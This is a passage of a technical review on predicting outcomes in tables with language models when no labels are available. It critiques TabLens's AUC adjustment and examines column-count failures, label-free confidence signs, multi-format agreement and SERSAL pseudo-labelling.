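Few companies publish tests on private data, so researchers also use public tables that appeared after a model's training data ended. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) built TabLens, a benchmark that includes 24 established tables and eight released after October 2024. They tested mostly small or old language models without labelled examples and compared them with TabPFN-3 Plus, a table model that was pretrained on synthetic data and given 16 labelled rows.

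| Model | Labelled rows | AUC, established tables | AUC, new tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0.731 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 0.699 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0.689 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0.608 | 0.587 |
| TabPFN-3 Plus | 16 | 0.736 | 0.693 |

All the models did worse on the new tables. Grushina and colleagues conclude that the new tables are harder, because TabPFN-3 Plus, which had no memory of the established tables, also did worse. The argument is sound in principle, but their numbers are too uncertain to support it. They report TabPFN-3 Plus's AUC on the established tables as 0.736 in one place and 0.772 in another. GPT-4o-mini's AUC fell more than TabPFN-3 Plus's if the first figure is correct, but less if the second is. Eight tables are also too few to detect a modest effect of memory.

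A new table can cover a familiar subject. GPT-4o-mini reached an AUC of 0.995 on one of the eight tables, where the task was to classify stars as giants or dwarfs. Astronomy textbooks explain how to do this from a star's colour and brightness, so the model didn't need to have seen the table. Its AUC was 0.522 when predicting whether callers to a Kuwaiti health hotline were satisfied. The average of 0.664 combines subjects that the training text covers well with others it hardly covers, so it is a poor guide to performance on any particular new table.

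TabLens also tested the effect of including column names and a description of the task in the prompt. On the established tables, GPT-4o-mini's AUC was 0.625 with neither, 0.641 with only the description, 0.682 with only the names and 0.728 with both. With 64 labelled rows in the prompt, the difference between both and neither shrank to 0.032, and for GPT-4o-mini supplying only one was worse than supplying neither. Grushina and colleagues suspect that partial context interferes with what the model learns from the examples, but they didn't test this. A user with many labelled rows should probably supply both or check whether one alone helps.

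### When a backwards ranking counts as a good one

Grushina and colleagues made an unusual choice in calculating all of these TabLens scores for language models. They replaced any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus the AUC, so a ranking that scored 0.35 counts as 0.65. They reason that an inverted ranking still contains information, because one could reverse it to get a good one.

An inverted ranking is useful only to someone who knows it is inverted, and finding that out takes labels. A user without labels would act on the ranking and send help to the wrong patients. In the clinic where younger patients are more likely to have the disease, a model that confidently ranked patients backwards would score as well under this rule as one that ranked them correctly. On one of the eight new tables, about depression after childbirth, Qwen3-8B's published score of 0.753 could mean that the model ranked the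 women well or that it ranked them backwards, with an AUC of 0.247.

The rule also rewards guessing. Suppose a model gives random scores to 200 rows, half of them positive. Its AUC is 0.5 on average, but in any one test it will land a little above or below. With $m$ positive and $n$ negative rows, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}} = \sqrt{\frac{201}{12 \times 100 \times 100}} \approx 0.041.$$

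The average distance from 0.5 is about 0.8 times that, or 0.033. Since the rule counts every distance from 0.5 as a gain, pure guessing averages about 0.53. The gain is larger on small tables. One of the 24 established tables is a survey with only 51 rows. That leaves about 15 for testing, so guessing would average more than 0.6.

Grushina and colleagues also tested whether the language models did better than chance on the 24 established tables. They subtracted 0.5 from each model's AUC on each table and used a Wilcoxon test, which checks whether the positive differences outweigh the negative ones. If they used the adjusted AUCs, there were no negative differences, and even a model that guessed would have passed with a p-value of about one in 17 million. They describe the adjustment before the test and don't say that they returned to the original values.

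The published results for individual tables suggest that the analysis used the adjusted AUCs. TabLens also has eight tables that contain free text, each in three versions. Across these and the eight new tables, none of the 126 scores for language models given no examples is below 0.5. Four scores for the conventional models on the same text tables are below 0.5, so the adjustment seems to have helped only the language models. Readers can't rely on the test against chance until someone repeats it with the original AUCs. Some of the models would surely still pass, given results like the one on stars.

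The adjustment matters most for the 35 synthetic tables, which Grushina and colleagues filled with random numbers and labelled using random neural networks. The tables ranged from five columns with a linear labelling rule to 50 columns with a nine-layer network. From the simplest tables to the most complex, average AUC fell from 0.608 to 0.526 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.602 to 0.516 for Qwen3-14B. Grushina and colleagues interpret this as a complexity threshold, below which a model given no examples can replace up to about 16 labelled rows.

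But the prompts for these tables contained no column names, description or labelled rows. The model only had rows of numbers to sort into class 0 or class 1. A network that gives the opposite labels would have been just as likely, so no model can do better than 0.5 on average. A score of 0.608 must come from chance and the adjustment.

Chance and the adjustment could produce the fall as well. Suppose the model follows some arbitrary linear rule of its own, such as answering 1 when the numbers add up to more than zero. If its rule and the true one point in directions at an angle $\theta$, the adjusted AUC of its yes-or-no answers is

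$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|90^\circ - \theta|}{180^\circ}.$$

Two random directions are usually closer to perpendicular when there are more columns. The average of $|90^\circ - \theta|$ is about 23° with five columns and 6.5° with 50, which gives adjusted AUCs of 0.63 and 0.54. These are close to the published values, although 0.54 is only a rough guide because the most complex tables don't follow linear rules. The fall in AUC therefore isn't evidence that complexity reduces a model's knowledge, since the model couldn't have known anything about these tables.

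The synthetic tables are more informative when the prompt includes labelled rows. With 16 labelled rows, Qwen3-14B's AUC on the five-column tables rose from 0.602 to 0.748. Grushina and colleagues found no reliable improvement across the models on tables with ten or more columns.

### Why more columns make it harder to learn from examples

Garnelo and Czarnecki studied that difficulty in detail with Claude Opus 4.6. Their tests with randomly mixed columns pointed to the number of columns itself as the problem, since wider tables kept more of the original information and yet Claude did worse on them. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, they also tested four other explanations and rejected all of them:

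- **Overlapping classes.** They moved the rows of one class away from the others until the two no longer overlapped. Logistic regression improved a lot. Claude improved only slightly and stayed far behind even when the classes were completely separate.
- **The text format.** Writing a table row by row might make it hard to follow a column. They added the correct answer as an extra column, and Claude found and copied it almost perfectly from tables with up to 60 columns.
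- **Long numbers.** Rounding every value to one decimal place made no difference.
- **Too many predictions at once.** Asking for a half or a quarter as many predictions per prompt left accuracy at 63–64%.

They then expanded two-column tables, which Claude handled well, to as many as 64 columns by mixing the two original columns in different proportions. The extra columns contained no new information, but Claude's accuracy still fell quickly, evidently because it could read many columns but not combine them.

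With two columns, Claude behaved much like a method that copies the label of the nearest example, agreeing with it on 91% of points. On the ordinary tables, none of 252 conventional models agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of predictions. Giving those models random errors that increased with the number of columns barely improved the match. Claude therefore wasn't just using a familiar method and guessing more often as columns were added. Garnelo and Czarnecki leave open what it was doing instead.

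Claude's explanations didn't help. When asked to state its rule for each of 20 two-column tasks, Claude gave a rule that didn't fit the data in 14. In four of these, its predictions were largely right anyway, so a user who judged Claude by its explanation would have rejected good answers. In the other ten, the predictions were also wrong.

The title of their paper is broader than the evidence. Their main experiments used one model from early 2026, which had to answer in a single pass without writing code. A model that can run code could train logistic regression on the same rows, although that wouldn't help a user who has no labels. The columns also had no names, so the experiments tested learning from examples and provide little evidence about predictions that rely on subject knowledge. Garnelo works for a company that develops a competing kind of table model, which is another reason for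 someone else to repeat the experiments.

Visa's results also show that language models can handle tables with many columns. Newer models ranked payments better than older ones despite the hundreds of fields, and VRLLM, with only about a billion parameters, beat Visa's production model after training on labelled payments. The difficulty that Garnelo and Czarnecki found may therefore be specific to learning from rows in a prompt. Newer models may be better at that too, but the Visa tests can't show this because they gave the general models no labelled rows.

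## Warning signs that need no labels: 316 prediction tasks and five confidence measures

A user without labels can still run a language model over a whole table and study the model's scores. If the scores showed which tables the model can't handle, the user could set those tables aside before acting on any prediction. Ren and colleagues tested this on 316 prediction tasks and found one sign that helps, but not reliably enough to replace labels.

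The tasks came from 31 public tables on subjects such as health, credit, taxi rides and air travel. The four models, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model answered a question with two lettered options for up to 1,000 rows of each table, and the researchers turned the token probabilities into a risk score. They also collected each model's stated confidence for each row.

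In 31 of the 316 tasks, the model predicted each table's usual outcome. The other 285 tasks left that outcome out, and the model predicted a different column from the rest. For a numeric column, it predicted whether the value was above the median, and for a categorical column, whether the value was the most common one.

### Scores that are too high or too low throughout

On the 31 usual outcomes, the median AUC was 0.72 for GPT-4o mini, 0.71 for Llama and 0.82 for GPT-4o. Individual tasks ranged from above 0.9 to below 0.5, as these eight show:

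| Task | GPT-4o mini, AUC | GPT-4o mini, ECE | GPT-4o, AUC | GPT-4o, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi rides in Mexico City | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Deaths of critically ill patients | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Malignant breast tumours | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Sepsis within six hours | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
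| California homes above $200,000 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Credit risk | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Gamma rays in telescope data | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.28 |

GPT-4o mini's AUC fell below 0.5 on six of the 31 tasks. On four of them it was probably guessing. With 1,000 rows, half of them positive, the AUC of random scores has a standard deviation of about 0.018, so values of 0.48 or 0.49 could easily arise by chance. On the other two, credit risk and the telescope, the AUC is low enough to suggest that the model had part of the relationship backwards.

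Calibration was again a poor guide to ranking. Of the 31 tasks, GPT-4o mini had its lowest ECE on sepsis, which it predicted only a little better than chance. Its ECE on breast tumours was 0.57, although it ranked the tumours fairly well.

Much of the miscalibration came from tables on which a model's scores were too high across the whole scale or too low across the whole scale. Ren and colleagues see this as contradicting earlier reports of overconfidence, but the two findings overlap. If 60% of the rows scored 0.9 are positive, those scores are both too high and overconfident. If 10% of the rows scored 0.4 are positive, the scores are also too high, but the model is underconfident because it should have been surer of a negative outcome. Gemma 7B's census scores, which put nearly everyone above $50,000, had the same uniform error.

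Users can correct some of this without labelled rows if they know the base rate from another source, such as a hospital's published admission rate. They can set $a = 1$ in the Platt formula and choose $b$ so that the average score matches the base rate. This shifts all the scores in the same direction without changing the order of the rows, so it can't repair a bad ranking. An average score far from the base rate is also an easily checked warning that the scores aren't probabilities.

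### Confidence helps most on tasks the model already does well

A user may also want to know which individual rows to doubt. Ren and colleagues derived confidence from the risk scores and tested how well it predicted the model's errors. The AUC ranged from about 0.4 to nearly 0.9 across tasks, and was highly correlated with the AUC for the outcome itself. Confidence therefore separated right from wrong answers mainly on tasks where the model already predicted well, and was of little use where it predicted badly and a user most needs a warning.

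The correlation is partly arithmetic. Suppose a model's scores for a table are all above 0.5. It then predicts a positive outcome for every row, so only its predictions for the positive rows are correct, and its confidence in each prediction is the risk score. Comparing the confidence of correct and incorrect predictions then means comparing the scores of positive and negative rows, so the failure-prediction AUC equals the ordinary AUC. The same is true if all the scores are below 0.5. Real scores usually fall on both sides, which weakens the relationship, but scores unrelated to the outcome still don't help a user much in identifying wrong predictions. If the scores tend to be higher for negative rows than for positive ones, the most confident predictions tend to be the least accurate.

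Sending low-confidence rows to a human is therefore reasonable when GPT-4o mini predicts deaths in hospital, but close to pointless when it predicts readmission. Users first have to find out which situation applies to their task.

### Self-rated skill and average confidence

Ren and colleagues compared several ways of guessing a model's AUC on a whole task without labels:

| Sign | GPT-4o | The three smaller models |
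|---|---|---|
| Model's rating of its own skill | Some correlation with AUC | No correlation |
| Average confidence over all rows | Strong correlation | Much weaker correlation |
| AUC on the table's other columns | Poor predictor | Poor predictor |
| Spread of the risk scores | Best predictor, $R^2$ = 0.605 | Best predictor, $R^2$ = 0.270 for Llama |

The $R^2$ values are for a straight-line fit between the sign and the AUC across tables.

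The simplest warning sign is the model's own estimate of how well it will do. Given a description of the table and the target, each model predicted its AUC and rated its confidence in the task on two scales, 1 to 5 and 0 to 1. Only GPT-4o's answers were related to its actual results. Ren and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at predicting their own performance.

Four models are too few to establish a trend, and later evidence is less encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks that did not involve tables. Every model overestimated its chances, but most were better than random guessing at predicting which tasks they would succeed at. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models. After seeing examples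 of their own failures, only some models became less overconfident.

Average confidence over all rows worked well as a warning sign for GPT-4o but much less well for the other models. A model can also be confident about every row regardless of the task, as Qwen was in the kidney study. Dasula and colleagues needed labels and a trained model to estimate when Qwen was right.

### Whether the subject predicts failure

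A more demanding check tests the model on columns whose values the user already has. Someone who wants to predict admissions could hide each patient's blood pressure, ask the model whether it is above the median, and score the answers. For all four models, the average AUC on these other columns was a poor predictor of the AUC on the real outcome, even though a model that understands the table should do well on both.

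The reason is that results varied greatly within each table. Ren and colleagues split the variation in AUC into differences between tables and differences among the columns of one table, and calculated

$$\text{share due to the table} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

The table accounted for only 19% of the variation for GPT-4o mini and 13% for Llama. In many tables, GPT-4o mini predicted some columns with an AUC above 0.9 and others with an AUC below 0.5. Ren and colleagues warn that this matters for people who use language models to simulate survey respondents. A model that reproduces the known answers well may still fail on a question the survey did not ask.

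A table's broad subject, such as diabetes, is not a reliable guide to GPT-4o's performance either. On three of the 31 tables, the task is to predict who has diabetes, and GPT-4o's AUCs were 0.82, 0.82 and 0.72. On a fourth, the task is to predict which diabetic patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and its AUC was 0.49.

Some columns are hard for any model to predict, however, which hides differences in what the language model knows. Dividing its AUC by XGBoost's allows for this. Suppose it has these results on two columns in each of two tables:

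| Column | XGBoost's AUC | Language model's AUC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table A, easy column | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Table A, hard column | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Table B, easy column | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Table B, hard column | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The language model's AUC varies mostly within each table, but the ratio varies only between tables, because the model is consistently better on table A. In the actual results, using the ratio raised the share of variation due to the table to 53% for GPT-4o mini and 48% for Llama.

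Subject knowledge therefore seems to matter, although Ren and colleagues also found no evidence that models are reliably good in some domains and bad in others. The 53% is hard to interpret precisely because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, not zero. If XGBoost reaches only 0.55, a language model that guesses still gets a ratio of 0.91, which looks like near-perfect knowledge. Subtracting 0.5 from both AUCs before dividing would avoid this, but the result would be unstable for columns that XGBoost can barely predict.

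The 19% figure is more relevant to a user without labels. The XGBoost correction requires labels, and the language model's predictions are equally useless in practice whether nobody can predict the outcome or only the language model fails to.

### The spread of the risk scores

The best warning sign, and one of the easiest to calculate, was the standard deviation of a model's risk scores across the rows of a table. Ren and colleagues tried it because they had noticed that models often fail by giving nearly the same score to every row, when they can't distinguish the rows well enough to rank them.

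Ren and colleagues suggest using the spread to screen tasks. GPT-4o mini's average AUC was 0.84 on tasks where the standard deviation was at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 across all 31 usual outcomes. They don't say how many tasks passed the cut-off, so it is unclear how many useful tasks it would have rejected.

A standard deviation cut-off of 0.4 is very strict. Scores between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, and only when half of them are exactly 0 and half exactly 1. XGBoost's income scores were well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.90, but their standard deviation was about 0.32, so they would have failed the test. The cut-off works for GPT-4o mini because that model's scores tend to be extreme.

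Spread is therefore comparable only between tasks given to the same model. Instruction tuning made Llama 3 70B far more confident on the census data without changing its AUC. More extreme scores don't mean more skill in newer models either. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, gave four models the registry records of 675 cancer trials and asked for the probability that each trial would be completed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. Since its average answer was 67%, its standard deviation must have been above 0.4. Its AUC was the lowest of the four at 0.767, compared with 0.923 for Claude Opus 5.5. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.185 from giving every trial the true completion rate.

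The full distribution of a model's scores predicted its AUC somewhat better than the spread alone, especially for Llama. Ren and colleagues described each task by 201 percentiles of the model's scores and trained XGBoost to predict the AUC from them, always testing on tables that were not in the training set. GPT-4o mini tended to do well when its scores formed two clusters near 0 and 1, while Llama tended to do well when its scores were spread broadly over the scale. Because the pattern depends on the model, someone would have to repeat this work on many labelled tables for each newer model.

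All these tests used public tables, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the signs might work differently on data that a model has never seen. Fezzi found a gap in performance that exposure may partly explain. From a trial's design alone, with no title or number, the models could give the exact registry number for 43–69% of the 675 trials. GPT-5.5's AUC was 0.844 on these trials, with the number of patients withheld because it partly reveals the outcome. On 136 trials that ended after the model's training data did, its AUC was 0.647. The newer trials may also have been harder, but someone who tunes a screen on familiar tables could easily overestimate how well it will work on private ones.

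Grushina and colleagues propose a table's intrinsic dimensionality as a warning sign that doesn't use the model's scores. Intrinsic dimensionality is roughly the number of independent ways in which the rows vary, so two columns that always rise and fall together count as about one dimension. The researchers recommend predicting without examples when the dimensionality is below about nine, and collecting labels otherwise. The threshold comes from their synthetic tables, where AUC fell as dimensionality rose from 4.8 to 32. But no knowledge from training could have helped a model with those tables, so the fall can't show at what dimensionality such knowledge stops being useful. Until someone finds the same threshold on tables with meaningful columns, there is little reason to use it.

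### Two clinics with the same scores

A high spread shows only that a model's predictions differ between rows, and the higher predictions may go to the wrong rows. For example, two clinics could have identical records, each covering 500 older and 500 younger patients. A language model gives every older patient a 0.95 risk of disease and every younger patient 0.05. At the first clinic, 90% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones have the disease. At the second, the percentages are reversed because the clinic sees younger people only on referral.

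| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Average confidence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The first two rows of the table can be calculated without labels, and their values are the same for both clinics. Both clinics pass the spread test easily. Any other warning sign calculated without labels would also be the same for two tables with the same inputs, because it depends only on the records and the model's answers to them.

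Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Their setting is more favourable, because the user has plenty of labelled data from one place and unlabelled data from another. Even then, nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the other place without an assumption that fixes how labels there depend on inputs. One common assumption is that people with the same records have the same risk in both places, which is false for the second clinic.

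Methods that make such an assumption can still be useful. Garg and colleagues use labelled data to find the confidence threshold below which the share of predictions equals the error rate. If a model is wrong on 20% of the labelled rows, and 20% of its predictions have confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 35% of its predictions on new, unlabelled data are below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 35%. On shifts between image or text datasets, the method estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods. But at the second clinic it would predict the same 90% accuracy as at the first, because the confidence values are the same.

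Ren and colleagues report significant outliers, where widely spread scores did not come with a good AUC, but they don't name the tables. The telescope task is a possible example for GPT-4o mini. The model's ECE of 0.65 means its scores were off by at least 0.65 on average, while a score of 0.5 for every row would have been off by 0.5. The model may have put nearly every row at the same wrong extreme, which would show up as a low spread. It could also have used both extremes and often chosen the wrong one, in which case the spread would be wide and give no warning. The published AUC and ECE fit either explanation.

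A model can invert a ranking without being confident in it. On a table of two varieties of rice, Mistral 7B had an AUC of 0.27, the lowest of any model on the 31 usual outcomes, but its ECE was only 0.06. Strongly inverted scores can be that well calibrated only if they stay close to the base rate, so a spread test would probably have rejected the task. A model that gets the ranking wrong should have low confidence, as Mistral 7B did here.

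A user needs information that isn't in the records to tell the two clinics apart. A few labelled patients would be enough, and asking a receptionist why people come might be too.

### Asking about the same table in four formats

A user can ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answer changes, instead of asking the model how sure it is. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) compared both approaches on questions about tables, such as how many women competed in an event. These questions test reading and calculation, not prediction of an unknown outcome, because the answers are in the table. The paper tested five models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.

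On 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables, the models were right 66–76% of the time but stated an average confidence of 89–99.5%. Voss's headline calibration errors run from 0.35 to 0.64, but most of these are too high to be averages over the answers. GPT-4o's headline error, for example, is 0.345. It was right 76.2% of the time and stated 99.5% confidence on average, so its wrong answers can add at most 0.238 to the average distance between confidence and correctness, and its right answers at most 0.005, for a maximum of 0.243. Voss used a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE), which perhaps gave too much weight to confidence levels that the model rarely stated. The ordinary ECEs, from 0.23 to 0.30, are more believable and still bad. On TableBench, a set of 836 harder questions, they were between 0.32 and 0.64.

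Voss tested five measures of confidence. Two rely on the model's judgement of itself: its stated confidence, and its reply when asked in a separate turn whether its answer is correct. The other three measure agreement between repeated answers.

Multi-format agreement uses the fact that the same table can be written in several ways without losing any information. It works as follows:

1. Write the table in four formats: Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV (plain text with commas between the values).
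2. Ask the same question about each version, with the model set to give its most likely answer instead of a random draw. Any difference between the answers then comes from the format.
3. Put the answers in a standard form, so that "37 women competed" and "37" count as the same.
4. Take the most common answer, and use the share of the four answers that match it as the confidence.

If the answers from the four formats are 37, 37, 41 and 37, the final answer is 37 with a confidence of 0.75. The models were right more than 85% of the time when all four formats agreed, and less than 40% of the time when fewer than three agreed.

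Self-consistency keeps the format fixed and draws five answers at random from the model. The confidence is again the share that matches the most common answer. Semantic entropy uses the same five answers but also considers how the others are divided. It groups answers with the same meaning and calculates

$$c = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 5}, \qquad H = -\sum_g q_g \log_2 q_g,$$

where $q_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$. Suppose three answers are 37 and the other two are both 41. Self-consistency gives 0.6 and semantic entropy gives 0.58. If the other two are 41 and 29, self-consistency is still 0.6, but semantic entropy falls to 0.41 because the model seems less settled.

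The failure-prediction AUCs for two of the models were:

| Measure | Calls per question | Llama, Wikipedia tables | Llama, TableBench | Gemini, TableBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Asking if the answer is correct | 2 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Multi-format agreement | 4 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Self-consistency | 5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

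Across the four models that Voss tested with both approaches on TableBench, self-assessment scored 0.42 to 0.76 and repeated questioning 0.78 to 0.86. Gemini's second opinion, at 0.42, was worse than useless because the model tended to doubt its correct answers more than its wrong ones. The two approaches don't always divide this clearly. On the Wikipedia tables, Gemini's stated confidence scored 0.81 and its multi-format agreement 0.78, and on TableBench GPT-4o's second opinion scored 0.77.

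Multi-format agreement and self-consistency seem to catch partly different errors. For Llama on the Wikipedia tables, a weighted combination of the two scored 0.81, while neither scored above 0.75 alone. But choosing the weights required labelled questions.

Agreement between answers still overstates accuracy. Llama's average agreement across formats on the Wikipedia tables was 87%, while its accuracy was 70%. With only four formats, many questions also tie for the highest score. DeepSeek-V3 gave the same answer in all four formats for 61% of the Wikipedia questions, so the measure can't rank those questions against each other.

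### Stable answers to uncertain questions

These results don't transfer directly to predicting outcomes. A question about who competed has one right answer, so a model whose answers keep changing must sometimes be wrong. But suppose a patient has a 70% chance of being admitted to hospital and the model estimates this correctly. If it is set to give its most likely answer, it answers "yes" in all four formats. Multi-format agreement then assigns a confidence of 1.0 to a prediction that has a 30% chance of being wrong.

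Random sampling handles this better, because about 70% of the answers will be "yes". But it mostly reproduces the token probability, with some added error. Voss sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which reduces randomness and would turn a probability of 70% into about 77%. For outcome prediction, repeated sampling is mainly useful for models whose token probabilities aren't available.

The more serious gap is that a model can be consistently wrong. If it wrongly associates age with higher risk at the second clinic, it will do so in both Markdown and JSON. The decision models that Zhang and colleagues tested often made this kind of mistake.

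In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors in trivia and science questions. They sampled 15 answers to each question and counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Semantic entropy separated correct answers from errors on which the samples varied well, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four models, but its AUCs for self-consistent errors were only 0.36 to 0.54. This is nearly inevitable, because semantic entropy counts agreement among answers as a sign of correctness, and the answers agree on all self-consistent errors.

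Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied when a question was repeated, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So as models improve, repeated questioning may miss a growing share of the remaining errors. The models tested are old, and the trend may not have continued.

Tan and colleagues suggest using a second model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They also trained small classifiers to detect errors from a model's internal activations. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, such a classifier had an AUC of 0.79 on self-consistent errors, and adding a second model's activations raised it to 0.87. Training the classifiers required labelled questions, but comparing two models' answers does not.

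A second model may help less with tables than with trivia. Two models that have read the same general writing about age and disease will probably make the same mistake at the second clinic, and several of the newest models ranked Visa's payments similarly. Across the 31 tables of Ren and colleagues, the AUCs of GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B rose and fell together, with an $R^2$ of 0.497. Each model's AUC was more closely related to the other's than to XGBoost's, so the two language models shared strengths and weaknesses that the difficulty of the tasks doesn't explain. On credit risk, all four models had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.50.

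Even so, the comparison takes little effort and would have exposed some bad failures. In grading brain tumours, GPT-4o mini had an AUC of 0.88 and Llama had 0.35. With AUCs that far apart, the two models must rank many patients differently. A user would see this disagreement without any labels, but would not know which model to believe.

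## A small model trained on the language model's own confidence: the random-label table

A user without labels can also train a small conventional model on a language model's predictions, using them as pseudo-labels. The small model needs little compute, even for millions of rows, and can end up better than the language model, but it is never trained on true outcomes. Several methods of this kind use the language model's own confidence to select pseudo-labels, so they fail when that confidence is misplaced.

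SERSAL trains a small model on the language model's own confidence. In *Small Models Are LLM Knowledge Triggers for Medical Tabular Prediction*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on ten public medical tables with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old. With GPT-3.5, it improved on the language model's own predictions for every table, often by a wide margin. On a table of random data, it scored well below guessing.

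### How SERSAL works

SERSAL runs in rounds of three steps:

1. The language model scores every unlabelled row. The prompt lists a patient's measurements and asks for the likelihood of a disease, from 0 to 1.
2. A small neural network for tables, FT-Transformer, learns to predict these scores from the columns, while setting aside scores that look like mistakes.
3. The small network scores all the rows again, and the language model trains on the new scores. The updated language model then starts the next round.

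The final predictions come from the small network. Most of the published results use a single round, which ends before step 3, so they show what the network gained from the language model's original scores.

The small network can be more accurate than the language model it learns from when the language model's mistakes are irregular. Suppose 100 patients have nearly the same measurements and all have heart disease. The language model gives 70 of them a high score and 30 a low one, for no consistent reason. A network trained on all 100 scores learns that such patients usually score high, so it gives all of them a high score. The language model scored each patient separately, so it could not detect the inconsistency.

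SERSAL sets aside likely mistakes by adapting *DivideMix* (2020), an algorithm for training image classifiers on unreliable labels. DivideMix relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn regular patterns before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, a label that fits the general pattern therefore has a low loss. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label, so it is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1.

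DivideMix fits two bell curves to the losses of all the rows, one for low losses and one for high, and calculates the probability that each row belongs to the low-loss group. SERSAL treats a label as clean if this probability is at least 0.9. Otherwise, it ignores the label and uses only the columns. It also trains two networks at once, each choosing the clean labels for the other, because a single network tends to reinforce its own mistakes.

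### Where SERSAL relies on confidence

The filter depends on how easily the network can fit a label, not on the language model's confidence, which matters in three other places.

The pseudo-labels are soft, so the network trains on a score of 0.8 without rounding it to 1. High-confidence scores therefore influence training more than low-confidence ones.

SERSAL also uses the language model's confidence to decide when to stop training. A network that trains for too long starts to memorise wrong labels, so people usually stop training when its results on a set of correctly labelled rows no longer improve. SERSAL has no such rows. It instead uses the rows that the language model scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, rounds those scores to 1 or 0, and treats them as correct labels. It also uses these rows to choose one of the filter's settings.

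Finally, the user has to decide whether to run another round. Yan and colleagues suggest that the user could measure the network's AUC or accuracy on the stopping set, again treating the language model's confident answers as the truth. The user could instead run a fixed number of rounds, as Yan and colleagues did in their experiments, or use a set of rows labelled by experts.

Further rounds make confidence less meaningful. Before the language model trains on the network's scores, SERSAL sharpens each score $p$ to

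$$p' = \frac{p^{10}}{p^{10} + (1-p)^{10}}.$$

This raises a score of 0.6 to 0.98, and any score above 0.56 to more than 0.9. A language model that reproduced these scores exactly would put nearly every row in the next stopping set, including rows it was originally unsure about. Yan and colleagues limit the fine-tuning to three passes through the data, so the real effect is probably weaker.

### The gains on medical tables

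The table below shows AUCs for GPT-3.5 alone, one round of SERSAL, and two versions of SERSAL with a part removed. The "hard labels" version rounds every score to 0 or 1. The version without a stopping set trains for 100 passes through the data. The last column shows FT-Transformer trained on true labels.

| Table | GPT-3.5 alone | SERSAL | Hard labels | No stopping set | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
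| Heart disease | 0.719 | 0.914 | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.882 |
| Hepatitis C | 0.685 | 0.851 | 0.758 | 0.474 | 1.000 |
| Liver disease | 0.768 | 0.794 | 0.783 | 0.594 | 0.789 |
| Stroke | 0.630 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.747 | 0.830 |
| Early diabetes | 0.857 | 0.864 | 0.872 | 0.759 | 0.996 |
| Average of ten | 0.751 | 0.842 | 0.808 | 0.729 | 0.887 |

On average, SERSAL closed about two-thirds of the gap between GPT-3.5 and a network trained on true labels. More rounds helped a little, raising the average AUC to 0.857 after the second and 0.865 after the third. GPT-3.5 also improved, reaching an average AUC of 0.826 after training once on the network's scores and 0.842 after training on them twice.

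For heart disease, SERSAL seems to beat training on true labels, but the test set had only about 61 patients, and a three-point difference on so few could easily be chance. The gain of nearly 20 points over GPT-3.5 is too large to be chance. Yan and colleagues report no repeat runs, and some of their comparison figures look odd. On the anaemia table, GPT-3.5's AUC was 0.9043 with the plain prompt and with two other prompts, although different prompts would normally change at least a few scores across about 3,000 test rows.

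They also report that SERSAL does better with GPT-4, with an average AUC of 0.877. They don't give GPT-4's own AUCs for these tables, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from SERSAL and how much from a better language model.

SERSAL ranked the patients in the liver table well but didn't give the user a usable cut-off. Its accuracy was 65.5% after one round and 70.7% after two. Predicting liver disease for everyone would have been more accurate, since 71.5% of the patients had it.

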